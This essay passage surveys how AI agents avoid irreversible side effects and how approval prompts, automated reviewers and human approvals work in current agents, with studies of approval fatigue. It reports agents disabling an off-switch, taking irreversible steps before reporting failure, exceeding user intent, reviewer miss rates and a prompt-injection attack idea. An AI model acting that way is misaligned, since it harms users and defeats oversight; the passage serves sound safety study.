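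*Q*ᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect under extra goal *i*. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty divided by a scale factor. Surprisingly, the extra goals can be random. Five were enough in the box experiment, apparently because an action that wrecks one goal tends to get in the way of many others, including the one the designer forgot to specify.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, for a reason shown by an experiment in which the agent had to disable its off-switch within two steps to stay on and reach its goal. An agent penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, since staying on loses nothing. With the full method, the agent left the switch alone and failed its task, as the designers wanted.

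That success needed an agent that could look several steps ahead. A simpler version that compared the two choices only one step ahead disabled the switch. It could still disable the switch after one step of doing nothing, so the difference between the choices looked small. The result also depends on λ. In these experiments, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue the extra goals and its net reward was 1 − λ. The agent finishes the job at λ = 0.67, where the net reward is 0.33, but never at values above 1, where it is negative.

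Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, had the agent learn from experience which actions are irreversible. They reasoned that irreversible events always happen in the same order. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass and a rubber ball dropped from a table. The glass is always on the table first and on the floor afterwards. The ball bounces back, so the two orders appear about equally often in records of it. A neural network that learns to put shuffled pairs of observations in order therefore also learns, roughly, what can be undone.

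The agent can use this estimate in two ways. It can be penalized for transitions that look irreversible, in which case it may still make them if the reward is large enough. Or it can reject any action whose estimated reversibility falls below a threshold and pick again until it finds an acceptable one. The researchers tested the second rule on a field where walking on the grass permanently spoils it. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent learned to reach its goal along the stone path without ever stepping on the grass, although it learned more slowly than an unrestricted agent.

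This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the network had learned about grass beforehand from the records of an agent that moved at random and presumably trampled plenty of it. The method therefore needs some damage to happen before it can learn to recognise it. It can also mistake habit for irreversibility. If the office manager always opens the invoice before the delivery note, the records show a fixed order, even though she could open them in either order. The threshold also has no safe setting, because the agent misses irreversible actions if it is too low and can't learn its task if it is too high.

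Later work has tried to extend these methods beyond small grids. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with large, randomly generated worlds, and avoided many side effects with a single random extra goal. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines the ordering idea with rollback, so that an agent can return to an earlier state. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers. Their method keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target by adjusting the strength of the penalty as the agent works. But it becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, so it suits frequent small errors better than irreversible ones, such as losing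 the only copy of a drawing.

Most researchers working on language-model agents have stopped trying to make the agent discover irreversibility for itself. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), they have mostly tested finished agents, while guards such as *POLAR* block actions from outside the model. Waghmare and Sufi's labels belong to the same approach. The "small agents" study tried training instead, but none of the trained versions learned to ask which person the user meant when a task involved an ambiguous contact, such as two people called Anna.

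Larger models also have trouble. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but stop on the other because it contains a single flaw. One example is a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. A careful agent checks that it can get the new seat before giving up the old one. Some agents took the irreversible step first and then said they could not do the task. So a developer can't yet count on the model to notice that it is about to close off an option.

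### Asking a mentor

None of these penalties determines when an agent should ask a person for help. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that learns to detect irreversible states and uses this to decide when it needs somebody to intervene. This works well for a robot stuck behind a table, because a person can lift it out. It is less useful to the joinery workshop, where calling the office manager after the archive is gone achieves nothing.

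Plaut and colleagues at Berkeley have studied the harder case, in which the agent must ask before making an error that nobody can repair. They start with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent in an unfamiliar place has two actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. If the agent can learn only by trying them, no method can guarantee a good result. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake or start again.

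*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has a mentor. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent aims to get through all the steps without a catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. Its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks build up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps.

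Their first result is negative. In the general case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst circumstances, even if the mentor would have avoided one every time. To do better, the agent needs some way to apply an answer about one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume the following:

- If an action was safe in one situation, it is about as safe in a similar one, and the possible difference grows in proportion to the distance between them.
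- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes.
- The agent can measure exactly how far its present situation is from those it has already asked about.

The agent works out what it would do by default and looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it follows its default, but occasionally asks at random so that it keeps learning. Under these assumptions, as the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

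*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee from avoiding disaster to doing the job well. Over *T* steps, the number of questions the agent asks and its total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor both grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Because the power is below 1, both quantities, averaged per step, fall towards zero as *T* grows.

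How fast the rate of asking falls depends on how many numbers it takes to describe the situation. Leaving out constant factors, an agent taking a million steps asks about 32,000 questions (on 3% of steps) if the description takes one number, and about 530,000 (on more than half) if it takes ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are barely better than constant asking when the description takes many numbers, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They also point out that measuring similarity perfectly amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, which nobody knows how to do.

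The mentor in these results has a different task from a person answering approval prompts. The mentor demonstrates an action, whereas an office manager looking at a prompt has to spot what is wrong with the agent's proposal. In the model, the mentor also never tires, so the millionth answer is as good as the first. The agent's safety is measured against the mentor's own, so if the mentor approves everything, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as somebody who approves everything.

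The theory doesn't support asking every time, either. Under the positive result, the agent can safely stop asking about things it has seen before, which a fixed approval rule never allows. But a fraudulent invoice can look almost exactly like a genuine one. If the agent's measure of similarity treats a changed account number as just a few altered digits, the agent will not ask, and the assumption behind the guarantee will fail for a payment that needed checking. Where somebody is trying to make a dangerous case look familiar, the earlier negative result may be the better guide.

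### When waiting does the damage

Waiting isn't always the safe choice, although the discussion so far has treated it as one. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. If doing nothing is the baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Waiting for permission can also cause irreversible losses in office work. The registration of the workshop's web address may lapse at midnight, after which a stranger can buy the address. If the agent finds a customer list on a public page, every minute it waits for permission to take the page down gives somebody else a chance to copy the list. An approval rule that covers only what the agent does, and treats silence as a refusal, will make these losses more likely.

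Bernanke's condition already weighs the cost of deferring, which the approval formula adds to the cost of asking. Suppose the timber merchant offers 2% off the €2,380 invoice, or €47.60, for payment by midnight. If one payment in a thousand is wrong and the office manager catches 90% of those, a request for approval saves €2.14 on average, or €1.64 after the cost of reading it. The workshop therefore loses by asking if the chance that the office manager replies too late for the discount is more than about 3.4%.

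The objection limits the case for requiring approval but doesn't overturn it. Most payments can wait until morning with little or no harm, while money sent to a thief is gone. Where waiting is harmful, it matters more what the agent does when nobody answers its request. That default should probably be different for taking down a leaked list than for paying a new supplier.

A related difficulty is that every action closes some option. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the example of someone who goes hiking and so can't reach the airport as quickly. Some tasks also require irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette, and Ferret estimates that about half the levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, require at least one irreversible move. The agent with the penalty solved nearly all of them because it could still make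 such a move when the reward justified it, whereas the strict rejection rule would have blocked the move.

When an office manager has an agent pay a timber merchant, she wants the money to leave the account, so a rule should not count the payment as damage. But she also wants to be able to stop a payment she did not intend. An approval step preserves that option fairly well because it delays the payment without forbidding it.

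### From asking to having to ask

Option value gives some support to the further claim that the office manager should have no way to turn the question off. If she grants standing permission in January for a year of payments, she decides about all of them based on the average invoice, which is the mistake Henry described. Approving each payment separately lets her use whatever she learns from the invoice in front of her. But this helps only if she looks, and at a detection rate of 5% she hardly ever uses the option she has kept.

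The formula gives different answers for different users. A sole trader whose agent pays €12 for parking to the same council account gains about a cent from each approval request, which costs him €0.50. The reasoning that supports asking about machinery deposits implies that he should turn these requests off. He may well know the payee, the sums and the value of his own time better than the provider does. Granting permission is also usually reversible, because he can withdraw it later, though not for a payment already made.

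The user probably doesn't know *p*, the agent's error rate. At 20 payments a month and one mistake in a thousand, a user has a 79% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first year. The prompts will then look like a waste of time, even if each is worth €4.50. A provider with records of millions of payments can measure the error rate, which is a good reason to leave the prompts on by default and to show users the rate when they try to turn the prompts off. To justify removing the option to turn them off, the provider would also have to show that users ignore this information, or that the losses fall on someone other than the person making the choice.

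## Approvals that users cannot switch off in current AI agents

Providers disagree about when users should be able to approve an agent's actions in advance, as their rules for online purchases show. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, may find a product but will not buy it, because Anthropic prohibits purchases in every mode. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, checks with the user before it pays, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can pay with a stored card once the user has reviewed the shop, the items and the total, and has confirmed with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). For agents built on its Gemini models, Google normally blocks payments or requires confirmation for them, but developers can ask it to drop some kinds of confirmation.

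The table compares these and other rules. Those for Claude in Chrome date from August 2026, and those for Claude Code from late November.

| Product | Action | Asks, refuses or proceeds | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Buying, trading shares, opening an account, permanent deletion | Refuses | Anthropic |
| Claude in Chrome | Granting an authorization, entering sensitive information, changing permission settings | Asks in every mode | Anthropic |
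| Claude in Chrome | Most other actions | Asks, relies on an automatic review, or proceeds | The user, on the sites an administrator allows |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Reading, and changes that OpenAI considers low-risk | Asks or proceeds | The user, or the administrator of a managed workspace |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Actions that need additional safety review | Asks, without an "Always allow" button, or refuses | OpenAI, though some apps also have an "Allow all actions" setting |
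| Dots | Paying through ChatGPT Wallet | Asks, with a face or fingerprint scan | OpenAI |
| Muse | Buying, sending messages | Asks | Meta, though users can give standing permission for at least some messages |
| Agents built on Gemini's computer-use tool | Payments, messages, new accounts, file changes, legal terms | Asks, or Google blocks the action | Google, which developers can ask to disable some categories |
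| Claude Code | Most commands and file changes | Asks, relies on a second model, or proceeds | The user, unless an administrator has removed the looser modes |
| Claude Code | Deleting the home folder or the whole disk | Asks, and in some modes refuses if nobody answers | The user, in one mode only |

### What the boundaries leave open

Claude in Chrome has some of the strictest written rules, but they are not entirely consistent. Users choose among three modes. In the manual mode, the user approves a plan that names the websites Claude will visit. Claude then works within that plan without asking, except before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action. In the third mode, according to Anthropic, Claude "doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically".

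Yet the same guide lists three actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorizations, and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. This conflicts with the description of the third mode. If an agent in that mode reaches a form with a field for a customer's date of birth, it either stops to ask, contrary to the description, or fills in the field, contrary to the list. Possibly the third mode removes the pauses in the software, while Anthropic relies on the model's training to make it follow the lists. If so, a user who skips approvals has only the model's judgement for protection.

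The lists are also unclear in places. Claude needs permission to enter "potentially sensitive" information and is prohibited from handling "sensitive credit card or ID data", so a user may not know which rule covers a tax number. Claude asks before each download even on a site where the user has chosen to allow everything, but the list of actions that need permission in every mode doesn't include downloads. The prohibition on "permanent deletions" includes deleting emails as an example, although many mail services keep deleted emails in a bin for a while.

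Neither list includes sending a message or publishing a post. Anthropic says messages sent in the user's name have "real consequences" and deserve close attention, but it lets the user choose the mode. The joinery workshop could therefore have Claude post its new opening hours without anyone approving the text, unless the page was on a site where Anthropic requires approval for every action.

ChatGPT can act through connected apps, such as a mailbox or calendar, and its approval prompts sometimes include the option "Always allow". According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, this option does not appear for members of a managed workspace, for connections that became available automatically, or for actions that need additional safety review. An action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. OpenAI lists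 sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase among its examples, but doesn't specify which of them always get this review.

Users may be able to switch off the approval even where the button is missing. Some apps have a separate setting, "Allow all actions", that lets ChatGPT act without further prompts, although the standard account-wide menu does not offer it. OpenAI says that saved approvals do not override its safety protections and that ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action instead of asking about it, so a user who has allowed all actions might still get a prompt or a refusal for a purchase. Michael and Roesner found no such option in ordinary chat in mid-2026, so either OpenAI has since loosened the rule for some apps, or the rule varies between parts of the product.

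Muse's approvals are less fixed than Meta's description suggests, because at least some are defaults that a user can waive with one click, perhaps by mistake. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Robb had approved a message template containing the address and ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", though he expected Muse to check again before sending it and at first complained that it had acted without permission.

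The rule for purchases seems stricter. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet needs a security check. According to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, a dot can also pay with cards saved on a shop's website. Those purchases still need approval, but apparently not the security check.

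### Four places to put a rule

An approval rule can be set in the model's training or instructions, in the software around the model, in the provider's online service, or in a contract. Where it is set largely determines who can change it.

OpenAI relied on training to make ChatGPT agent, a browser agent released in 2025 and since withdrawn, ask for approval. A spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained the agent to ask before tasks with real-world consequences, such as online purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. Only the provider can change such a rule, by retraining the model. However, training makes a behaviour likely but does not guarantee it. If hidden text on a web page led the model to skip asking, the training would not otherwise stop the purchase.

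Instructions are much easier to change, because whoever writes them can delete them. Google publishes sample instructions for developers to give a Gemini agent. If the user asks it to send money, the agent should open the payment page, enter the recipient and the amount, and stop before clicking "Send". This is a good time to ask for approval because the user can check the completed form, not just a plan to pay. Google also labels accepting terms of service "FORBIDDEN" but then instructs the agent to ask the user for confirmation, so the rule requires approval rather than prohibiting the action.

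Users can also write instructions. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, dots start with built-in rules about when to ask, and users can add their own. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent "wait until I review before deploying", and in the automatic mode the reviewing model will block matching actions. Anthropic warns that this limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction in much the same way. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

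A rule in the surrounding software applies even if the model forgets it. Muse works on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, alongside a separate program called Sentinel, which must approve any action by Muse that reaches the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse cannot override Sentinel, which looks for an existing policy that permits the action and asks the user if there is none. Text that misleads Muse should therefore not disable the check, although Sentinel will still allow anything the user has already permitted.

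Whether users can switch off a software approval rule depends largely on who controls the computer. Meta runs the computer that Muse uses, so a user can give Sentinel more permissions but has no obvious way to remove it. Claude Code usually runs on the user's own machine and includes a mode that skips almost every check. ChatGPT's desktop app has a similar "full access" mode, which OpenAI says lets ChatGPT edit any file on the computer and run commands without approval. The user must enable that mode in the app's settings before it appears in the menu.

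Google's confirmation rules for Gemini are in its online service. At every step, the service returns the model's proposed action, sometimes with a decision that the action is allowed, needs confirmation or is blocked. Google has seven categories of action that can trigger a confirmation or a block:

- payments and regulated goods;
- changes to health, financial or government records;
- emails and other messages;
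- new accounts;
- changes to files, including sharing and deletion;
- cookie and privacy banners;
- legal terms and contracts.

Google can change these rules without anyone installing an update. A developer can ask Google to disable some of the categories, but Google treats this as a preference and may still require confirmation. Users of the finished product may never learn which categories those are. A separate check for hidden instructions in screenshots is off unless the developer turns it on.

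Google's service can require a confirmation, but the developer's program has to obtain it. A sample function in Google's documentation prints the reason for the confirmation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is a placeholder, and a comment beside it gives "TERMINATE" as the alternative, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have a program that approved every action without asking the user. The program would also send Google's service the same acknowledgment of the warning that it would send after a real click.

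Google's terms of service do not permit developers to bypass requests for human confirmation, according to *Computer Use model and tool*, a guide for Google's cloud customers. Developers may ask Google to require fewer confirmations, but they may not ignore the ones it still requires. Google can change these terms, but the user cannot and is probably not a party to them. A developer can still break the terms with one line of code, and Google can respond only if it finds out.

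Large customers can control approvals in ways that their employees cannot. An employee in a managed ChatGPT workspace gets no "Always allow" button, but her employer can preauthorize sensitive actions in ChatGPT Work, the version for longer tasks, according to SiliconANGLE. In Claude Code, administrators can also make the rules stricter by removing the automatic mode and the mode that skips checks from everyone's menu, and by requiring a prompt for particular connected tools.

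### Recognising the actions that need approval

Wherever the rule is, something has to recognise the actions it covers. Magentic-UI, an open-source research agent that Microsoft released in 2025, uses an "action guard" with two stages:

1. The developer labels each tool in advance, according to whether its actions are always, maybe or never irreversible. If the label is "always", the agent asks the user. If it is "never", the agent goes ahead.
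2. If the label is "maybe", a language model acts as a judge. It examines the particular action and decides whether the agent has to ask.

At the joinery workshop, scrolling down a supplier's page could be labelled "never" and using a payment tool "always". A mouse click would have to be "maybe", because it can open a menu or place an order. Ideally, the judge would let the agent open the menu but make it ask before placing the order.

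The labels settle easy cases predictably and with little computation. In a browser, however, almost everything important happens through clicks and typing, so the judge has to make most of the decisions that matter, and it can ask for approval unnecessarily or fail to ask when it should. Users of Magentic-UI can also choose how often it asks, so its approvals are defaults that users can change.

Claude Code's check on catastrophic deletions looks for the standard delete commands and compares their targets with a list of critical locations, including the whole disk, the user's home folder and the folder where the agent is working. A user's rule that allows the delete command does not override the check. The check is predictable but narrow, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands and that other kinds of commands can delete the same folders. When the software can't determine how the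 computer will read a complicated command, it may also ask for approval even if the command deletes nothing.

In the automatic mode, the second model reviews a much wider range of actions. By default, it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, but it lets Claude delete jobs that Claude started during the session. This distinction makes sense because the user is less likely to miss something that did not exist before the session.

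The user can lift many of these blocks by telling Claude exactly which action is allowed. One blocked action is a "force push", which overwrites the shared history of a software project. Writing "you can force-push" does not lift the block, because the user also has to name the branch, the line of work that Claude will overwrite. The approval normally covers only one action, as in the UT Austin lecture.

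Claude Code's requests to the reviewing model leave out the contents of files and web pages, so hostile text in them cannot influence the reviewer directly. This also gives the reviewer less information. For example, it can see that Claude is trying to send a message, but it may not have seen the email that Claude is answering.

A provider can also avoid most of these judgements by requiring approval for every change outside the agent's own system. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral, stops to ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. This is close to the read/write rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested. Such a rule doesn't depend on deciding which actions can be reversed, but it treats a new calendar entry the same as a message to every customer.

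All these methods can end in a request for approval, and the user may not be there to answer it. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when it needs approval. In Claude Code's automatic mode and the mode that skips checks, a terminal prompt about a catastrophic deletion waits two minutes for an answer. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command and tells the model what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. Anthropic does this so that an unattended session can keep working.

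When the user is away, this approval requirement blocks the action until they return. That is sensible for a command that would erase a disk, since the user can run it later, but less sensible for renewing a web address that expires at midnight. Dots avoid this problem when they do background research on their own initiative. Engadget reports that their connected tools can only read during this work, so they cannot send or change anything and do not need to ask for approval.

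### How the rules have changed

Since 2025, providers have tightened some of these rules and loosened others. When Anthropic began piloting its browser agent in August 2025, the agent asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as purchases, publishing and sharing personal data. A year later, Anthropic listed purchases as prohibited. It listed publishing neither as prohibited nor as needing permission in every mode, so it appears to have tightened the rule on purchases and relaxed the one on publishing.

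Anthropic's only stated reason for the prohibitions is to protect the user. Prompt injection is probably the main concern, because a browser agent reads pages that anyone can write, and Anthropic mentions actions that may indicate a prompt injection in the same sentence as purchases. The company doesn't seem to object to payments by agents in general, since its product for small businesses can pay a bill once the owner agrees.

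Developers can now ask Google to disable confirmation categories with the Gemini 3 models, an option its documentation doesn't describe for the older Gemini 2.5 model. Google doesn't explain the change in detail, but its example suggests a reason. A developer wants an agent to tidy a folder by archiving old logs, and disables the category for file changes. Otherwise the agent might stop to ask about what the user has already told it to do. Google still advises against using the tool for tasks where serious errors cannot be corrected.

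OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, appeared in January 2025 and was supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email, according to Futurism. In November 2026, ChatGPT Wallet added a face or fingerprint scan, which is harder to give by accident than a click. But OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits and conditions for particular products, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. If it does, the approval for each purchase will become a default that users can replace with a standing permission.

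Claude Code has mostly moved towards fewer approval prompts. Automatic review replaced manual approval as the usual starting mode in the terminal after Anthropic found that users approved nearly every prompt. For a time, even the mode that skips checks kept a prompt for catastrophic deletions. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made that prompt optional, in that mode only. It warned users to turn the prompt off only in an isolated environment whose contents they could accept losing.

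As the warning suggests, this could be reasonable on a temporary virtual machine, which programmers often use to run agents and then discard. If the agent erases one, the loss *L* is close to zero, and so is the value of asking first. If a user makes the same choice on an office computer, the workshop could lose all its drawings. Claude Code can't always detect which kind of machine it is running on, so Anthropic relies on the user to heed the warning and lets administrators block the mode.

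Meta executives told Axios that asking about every small action can undermine safety through approval fatigue (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta's agent, Muse, therefore asks about more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones go ahead if the user has already authorized them. The user can limit such a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. If Meta is right, approvals that users cannot switch off could undermine safety if they cover more than a few kinds of action.

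## Whether people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

Other companies besides Meta worry about approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both consider it a core weakness of confirmation prompts. How much it matters depends on the share of dangerous actions that people notice and refuse. In a large test from August 2026, people caught 13.6% of them, though the conditions were quite unlike a rare request to approve a payment.

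### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

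Only 143 testers refused to approve the command. Given the same commands, the automated reviewer in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 (89%). In 800 cases it blocked a command the tester had approved, and in six it would have allowed a command the tester refused.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

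Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the group that saw it after 50 prompts may have included more of the testers who clicked fastest from the start.

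Anthropic sells the automatic mode and published these results in the announcement that made it the default, so it had an interest in showing a wide gap. Still, an outside vendor recorded the answers, and a small bias could hardly explain a difference of 75 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk and may have assumed, correctly, that approving a destructive command would do no harm. The office manager would probably look longer at a request to delete her own firm's drawings.

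Anthropic also gives no rate of mistaken refusals for this test, for either the people or the reviewer. Without that rate, the comparison can't show how useful either would be in practice, because a reviewer that blocked every command would also catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

### What users do with everyday prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's March 2026 account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On their own, these rates are weak evidence that users miss dangerous actions, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests if 999 in every 1,000 were harmless.

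According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts off. About half of active users had written their own rules allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, and a Python program can delete a folder just as a delete command can.

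Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they keep watching. Anthropic's February study found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from about 5% to 9%. Interrupting works well enough for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it may come too late to stop a payment.

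In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though the true share is probably higher. One complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

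Anthropic also looked for harm in real work by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

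Users chose their own mode, so this was not a controlled comparison. Someone working on a live database may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous, and would then have more serious accidents in either mode. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose ten sessions in each mode did serious harm, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones. The shares would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, despite the equal number of harmful sessions.

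### How the automated reviewer decides

In Anthropic's account from March, an action in the automatic mode goes through up to three steps:

1. Claude Code allows actions that only read or search, along with any that the user's narrower rules permit.
2. It allows changes to files inside the project folder, because the programmer can examine and reverse them later.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, to the reviewing model. The model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chooses to block, it considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step.

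Claude Code also hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent tries to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code involves the user again.

The second look greatly reduces unnecessary blocks but misses more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With the second look, it blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. Because there were so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate with the second look could easily be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

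The 17% figure is for an earlier version of the reviewer. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether an upload's destination is public. After some of these changes, the reviewer missed 7% of the artificial attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, down from 12%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the project's shared history. The office manager's request to clear old files off the shared drive is just as vague. Perhaps the best reason to ask her is that she knows whether she meant the staircase drawings, while a model can only infer it from her words.

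The reviewer did far worse on vague requests in an independent test from April. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the agent should change or how much risk it could take. The reviewer missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because agents often did the damage by editing files inside the project, which the reviewer never checks. Even among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of those it should have stopped and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed.

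These rates, too, are probably out of date. But two tests only weeks apart gave miss rates of 17% and 81%, which shows how strongly the rate depends on the choice of cases. The testers' 13.6% comes from one set of commands in one kind of work, and could be just as sensitive to that choice.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) points out that automatic review still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test. He also wants independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, had made 720 attempts for Anthropic, and none succeeded. Willison suggests an attack that might still work. The instructions for a piece of software tell the agent to fetch some files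 with a particular tool before running the tests, and that tool steals data. A person who saw the request would quite possibly approve it too.

When Anthropic made automatic review the default in August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice relies on people being more careful than most of the testers were.

### Whether people read rare prompts more closely

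The August study did not test a prompt that appears only before irreversible actions, perhaps twice a week. The office manager might well read such a prompt more closely than the fifty-first request of the afternoon. There is a hint of this in Claude Code, whose users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

Plans come up less often than permission prompts, but they are also easier to read than commands, and users may reject one only because they prefer another design. The figure therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that people examine rarer decisions more closely. It also doesn't show that they would spot a wrong account number.

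People say they pay more attention when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 22% said they refuse blanket permission because they prefer to be asked each time.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. This is far better than 13.6%, but the test was easier because the prompts were in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Even so, 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

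People did not catch more out-of-bounds actions when they saw fewer prompts. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the 18 actions and asked about the other ten. This group approved 46% of the out-of-bounds actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18. The difference is small, and a test lasting a few minutes can't show how people would treat a prompt they see once a week. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that removing harmless prompts is enough to make people careful.

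A third group set rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Their approval rate is hard to compare with the other groups' rates because they saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. But removing the option to turn the prompts off would not by itself have made them refuse more actions, because they would have seen the same prompts.

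Security researchers found the same problem long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the older findings. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues reported that few Android users paid attention to the permissions screen when installing an app, and few understood it. Doctors also learn to click past routine drug alerts. A large field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt in 2013 was more encouraging, finding that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

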